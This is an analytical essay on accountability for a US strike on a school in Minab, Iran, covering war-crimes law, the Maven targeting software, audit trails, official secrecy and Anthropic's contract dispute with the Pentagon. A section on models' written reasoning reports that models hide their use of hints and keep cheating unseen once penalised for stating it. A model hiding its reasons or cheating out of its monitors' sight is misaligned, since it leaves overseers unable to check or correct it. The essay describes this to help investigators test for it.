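The case against the United States as a state is strong. The school was a fixed building, the data was years old, and unclassified satellite pictures showed the change. Orenstein, a retired Army lawyer, finds these facts hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, and regards the failure to verify as a violation in its own right. Kumar reports that more than 100 US-based experts similarly said in April that the strike probably broke the law of war and could be a war crime if those responsible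 were reckless.

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says that poor military judgement, including a mistake that kills civilians, is not by itself a breach of the duty to take precautions. This defence would be more convincing if the target were a launcher that had appeared on a road an hour earlier. Since 2023 the manual has also told forces to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

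Individual guilt is less certain. In March, Orenstein thought a war crimes prosecution unlikely because nobody in the chain of command seemed to have known about the school. CNN's sources have since said that senior commanders bypassed the databases' warnings about old entries. If they did, they knew of a general risk, which makes recklessness easier to argue. But the warnings did not mention this school, and a prosecutor would have to establish who saw the warnings, what each person understood and whether waiting was feasible.

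In September, the United Nations fact-finding mission went further and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to the passage quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). The article disputes the mission's reasoning, although its author has no doubt that American forces committed war crimes in the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, explains that the finding rests on a reckless failure to verify the target, and thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

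The word "indiscriminate" is difficult to apply here. It usually describes an attack that is not directed at a specific military objective, such as shelling a whole town, but the mission also found that the missiles were aimed at this building. Firing at a building without checking what it is might still count as indiscriminate, but that would have to be argued. The mission also named a state but no individual, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than the one required for a criminal conviction.

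No court is likely to settle the matter soon. The mission cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. The court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council referred the case, and the United States could veto a referral.

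Orenstein considers dereliction of duty the most realistic charge, if investigators can trace the failure to update the data to a particular person. This may be difficult because the failures at Minab built up over years. The officers who approved the final list are probably the easiest to identify, but they may not be the most at fault. Earlier cases give little reason to expect severe punishment. After American aircraft repeatedly struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. It did not call the attack a war crime, because it reserved that term for intentional acts, and Kumar describes the discipline that followed as minimal.

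The most direct account of Maven's role comes from Bloomberg, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some staff at Central Command had trusted its recommendations too much. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. He is probably right, but that person may have had no reason to doubt the old label.

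Overconfidence in Maven would not excuse the state. It might partly excuse a junior officer whose superiors had presented the software as reliable, and it would then count against those superiors. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* warns against treating human error as separate from the software, because the software affects how people process intelligence and make decisions. Orenstein similarly argues that if Maven or any tool like it took in old target labels without checking them, it may have made the error look analytically sound, though it did not create it.

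### What an investigator needs

An *audit trail* is the stored record of the data, model version, output and human decisions that led to an action. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* asks investigators to examine how forces may have used AI at each step, from gathering intelligence to taking precautions. Investigators can do this properly only if the system saved an audit trail at the time.

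| What the system should store | What it could settle about Minab |
|---|---|
| Each record used, as it stood that day, with its date and origin | Whether the military label came from a single old entry |
| The version and settings of every model, and the full instructions to any language model | Which software handled the site and what it was asked to do |
| What appeared on each user's screen, including warnings | Whether Maven's users saw the databases' warnings |
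| When each person opened the entry and its sources | Whether anyone looked at a recent picture |
| Each objection, who received it and what they did | What happened to the analyst's note of 2019 |
| The name and authority of each person who approved a step | Who accepted the risk of using old data |

The record has to show what the system showed planners at the time. If the database keeps only the latest version of an entry, a correction made in March would erase the label that planners saw in February. A language model's answers also vary from run to run, so an investigator who repeats a request months later and gets a harmless summary cannot conclude that the original was harmless.

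The Pentagon has since moved Maven off Claude. If Claude summarised any documents about the school, investigators would need the saved summary and, to test it properly, the same version of the model. It is unclear whether the Pentagon kept either.

Investigators can learn more from short recorded times than from long ones. Nobody can check a building's use in 20 seconds, but an officer whose folder stayed open for 20 minutes may have studied it or left the desk. Officers who know that a supervisor will count the minutes may also leave folders open without reading them, so investigators should look at which sources people opened as well as for how long.

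Lack of storage is a poor reason not to keep these records. At 50 megabytes for each of the 13,000 targets struck in Iran, the screens, text and still pictures would take up 650 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Video would need much more. A better objection is that an enemy who obtained the log would learn exactly how the headquarters works. This justifies keeping the log secret and well protected, with a copy outside the control of the command under investigation.

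### The limits of a model's written reasoning

Many language models can write out steps before giving an answer, and these steps look like an ideal audit trail. If a model ranks the warehouse first, the steps might include the intercepted signals and the lorries, and an investigator could check both.

A model's written reasoning may leave out what affected its answer. When researchers put a hint about the answer into a test question, models often use the hint without mentioning it in their written steps. If developers penalise a model during training for writing down plans to cheat, it may keep cheating without writing them down. Written reasoning is still worth storing, because it sometimes reveals mistakes that the final answer does not.

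These findings concern language models in general, not targeting tools, but they affect what an investigator can conclude. Suppose the model's written reasoning cites the signals and the lorries, but the ranking depended on the word "depot" in an old file name. The investigator could run the request many times with and without that word. If the warehouse drops down the list only when the word is missing, the word mattered, even if the written reasoning doesn't mention it. This test requires the original inputs and the original model. Such tests are even more important for detection models, which usually write no reasoning.

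### Secrecy and unpublished inquiries

Even a perfect record is of little use to the public if nobody outside the command can see it. Judging a commander requires knowing what the commander knew, and for Minab the United States holds nearly all of that evidence. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this law is not suited to giving the public the legal clarity it wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians. That is a good reason to be cautious in the first week, but it becomes weaker as months pass and the government continues to withhold the facts.

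States have a duty to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and Orenstein notes that Pentagon rules also require this. The military opened a 15-6 investigation, an administrative inquiry that establishes facts and makes recommendations. Kumar doubts that the investigators will consider whether anyone committed a war crime, because earlier administrative inquiries focused on the rules of engagement.

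The inquiry's findings were still unpublished in late November. Representative Jason Crow had asked the defense secretary for a release date by 26 October. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The UN mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

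Some secrecy is legitimate, because publishing everything could expose intelligence sources or prejudice a trial. But the Pentagon released a redacted version of its report on the *Vincennes* within two months of the 1988 disaster. It could do the same for Minab and state how old the data was, whether Maven recommended the site, and which checks failed, without naming a source or a junior officer.

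A military that stays silent also can't use the law in its own defence. If commanders had good reasons for trusting the entry, only the record can show that. Without the record, outsiders have to draw conclusions from leaks, and the families have no official account of why their children died.

### What the supplier answers for

A supplier does not approve strikes, but it can mislead the people who do. Its share of responsibility should cover what it controls: accurate claims about performance, warnings about known weaknesses, notice of changes, and software that keeps a usable log. If a commander uses a tool in snow after the supplier has warned that it fails there, most of the fault is the commander's, but a large part is the supplier's if it knew of the weakness and did not disclose it.

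Victims will find it hard to enforce this in American courts. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the government and companies involved in building the Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims, holding that the law's protection for combat activities also covered the contractors. The families instead received money through a 1996 settlement with Iran, in which the United States agreed to pay them $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

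Contracts are therefore the more practical way to hold suppliers to their duties. The government, as the buyer, can withhold payment, demand corrections or end the agreement. But it may not want to publicise faults in a system it chose and still uses, so victims cannot count on it to act for them.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also try to limit how the buyer uses their AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Its terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive,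 Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. The company refused on 26 February, two days before the war with Iran began.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The government holds that it may use the models for every lawful purpose. The case for this is that Congress, the courts and elected leaders decide what the armed forces may do, and voters cannot remove a company's executives. A contractual limit can also be unclear. Officers might disagree with a supplier about whether a partly automated air-defence system counts as autonomous warfare, and a commander under attack cannot wait for an answer. If several suppliers set different limits, the same operation could be allowed with one model and forbidden with another.

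The case for Anthropic's limits is that the law may permit uses that a model cannot yet handle safely. Directive 3000.09, for instance, does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. A developer may also know better than the buyer where its model fails. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, a much milder step than declaring the supplier a security risk. Anthropic argued in court that its designation as a security risk was arbitrary, exceeded the Pentagon's authority and violated the Constitution.

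The courts have ruled differently on the government's two designations of Anthropic. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which has a different legal basis. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk covered by the law. The court was deciding whether the department had sufficient grounds under a procurement statute, and it did not rule on the wisdom of Anthropic's limits.

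The judges delayed the effect of their ruling, and Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. The outcome may matter little for Maven, since the Pentagon had already moved that work to other models.

Neither of Anthropic's limits would have kept Claude out of the planning for Minab. The limit on American domestic surveillance did not cover the children there, and the limit on autonomous warfare did not apply because a system in which officers approve each target is not autonomous in the usual sense. Decision support would need a different limit, such as a ban on using the model to nominate a building unless a person has checked a recent picture of it. The supplier would then need a way to know whether the headquarters complied, and it usually has none on a classified network.

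The terms of use also affect who answers for the result. A company that can veto military uses has some of the control that the engineer lacks in the accountability-gap argument, so it bears some responsibility for the uses it allows. A government that insists on deciding every lawful use itself has a weaker case for blaming the supplier when one goes wrong.
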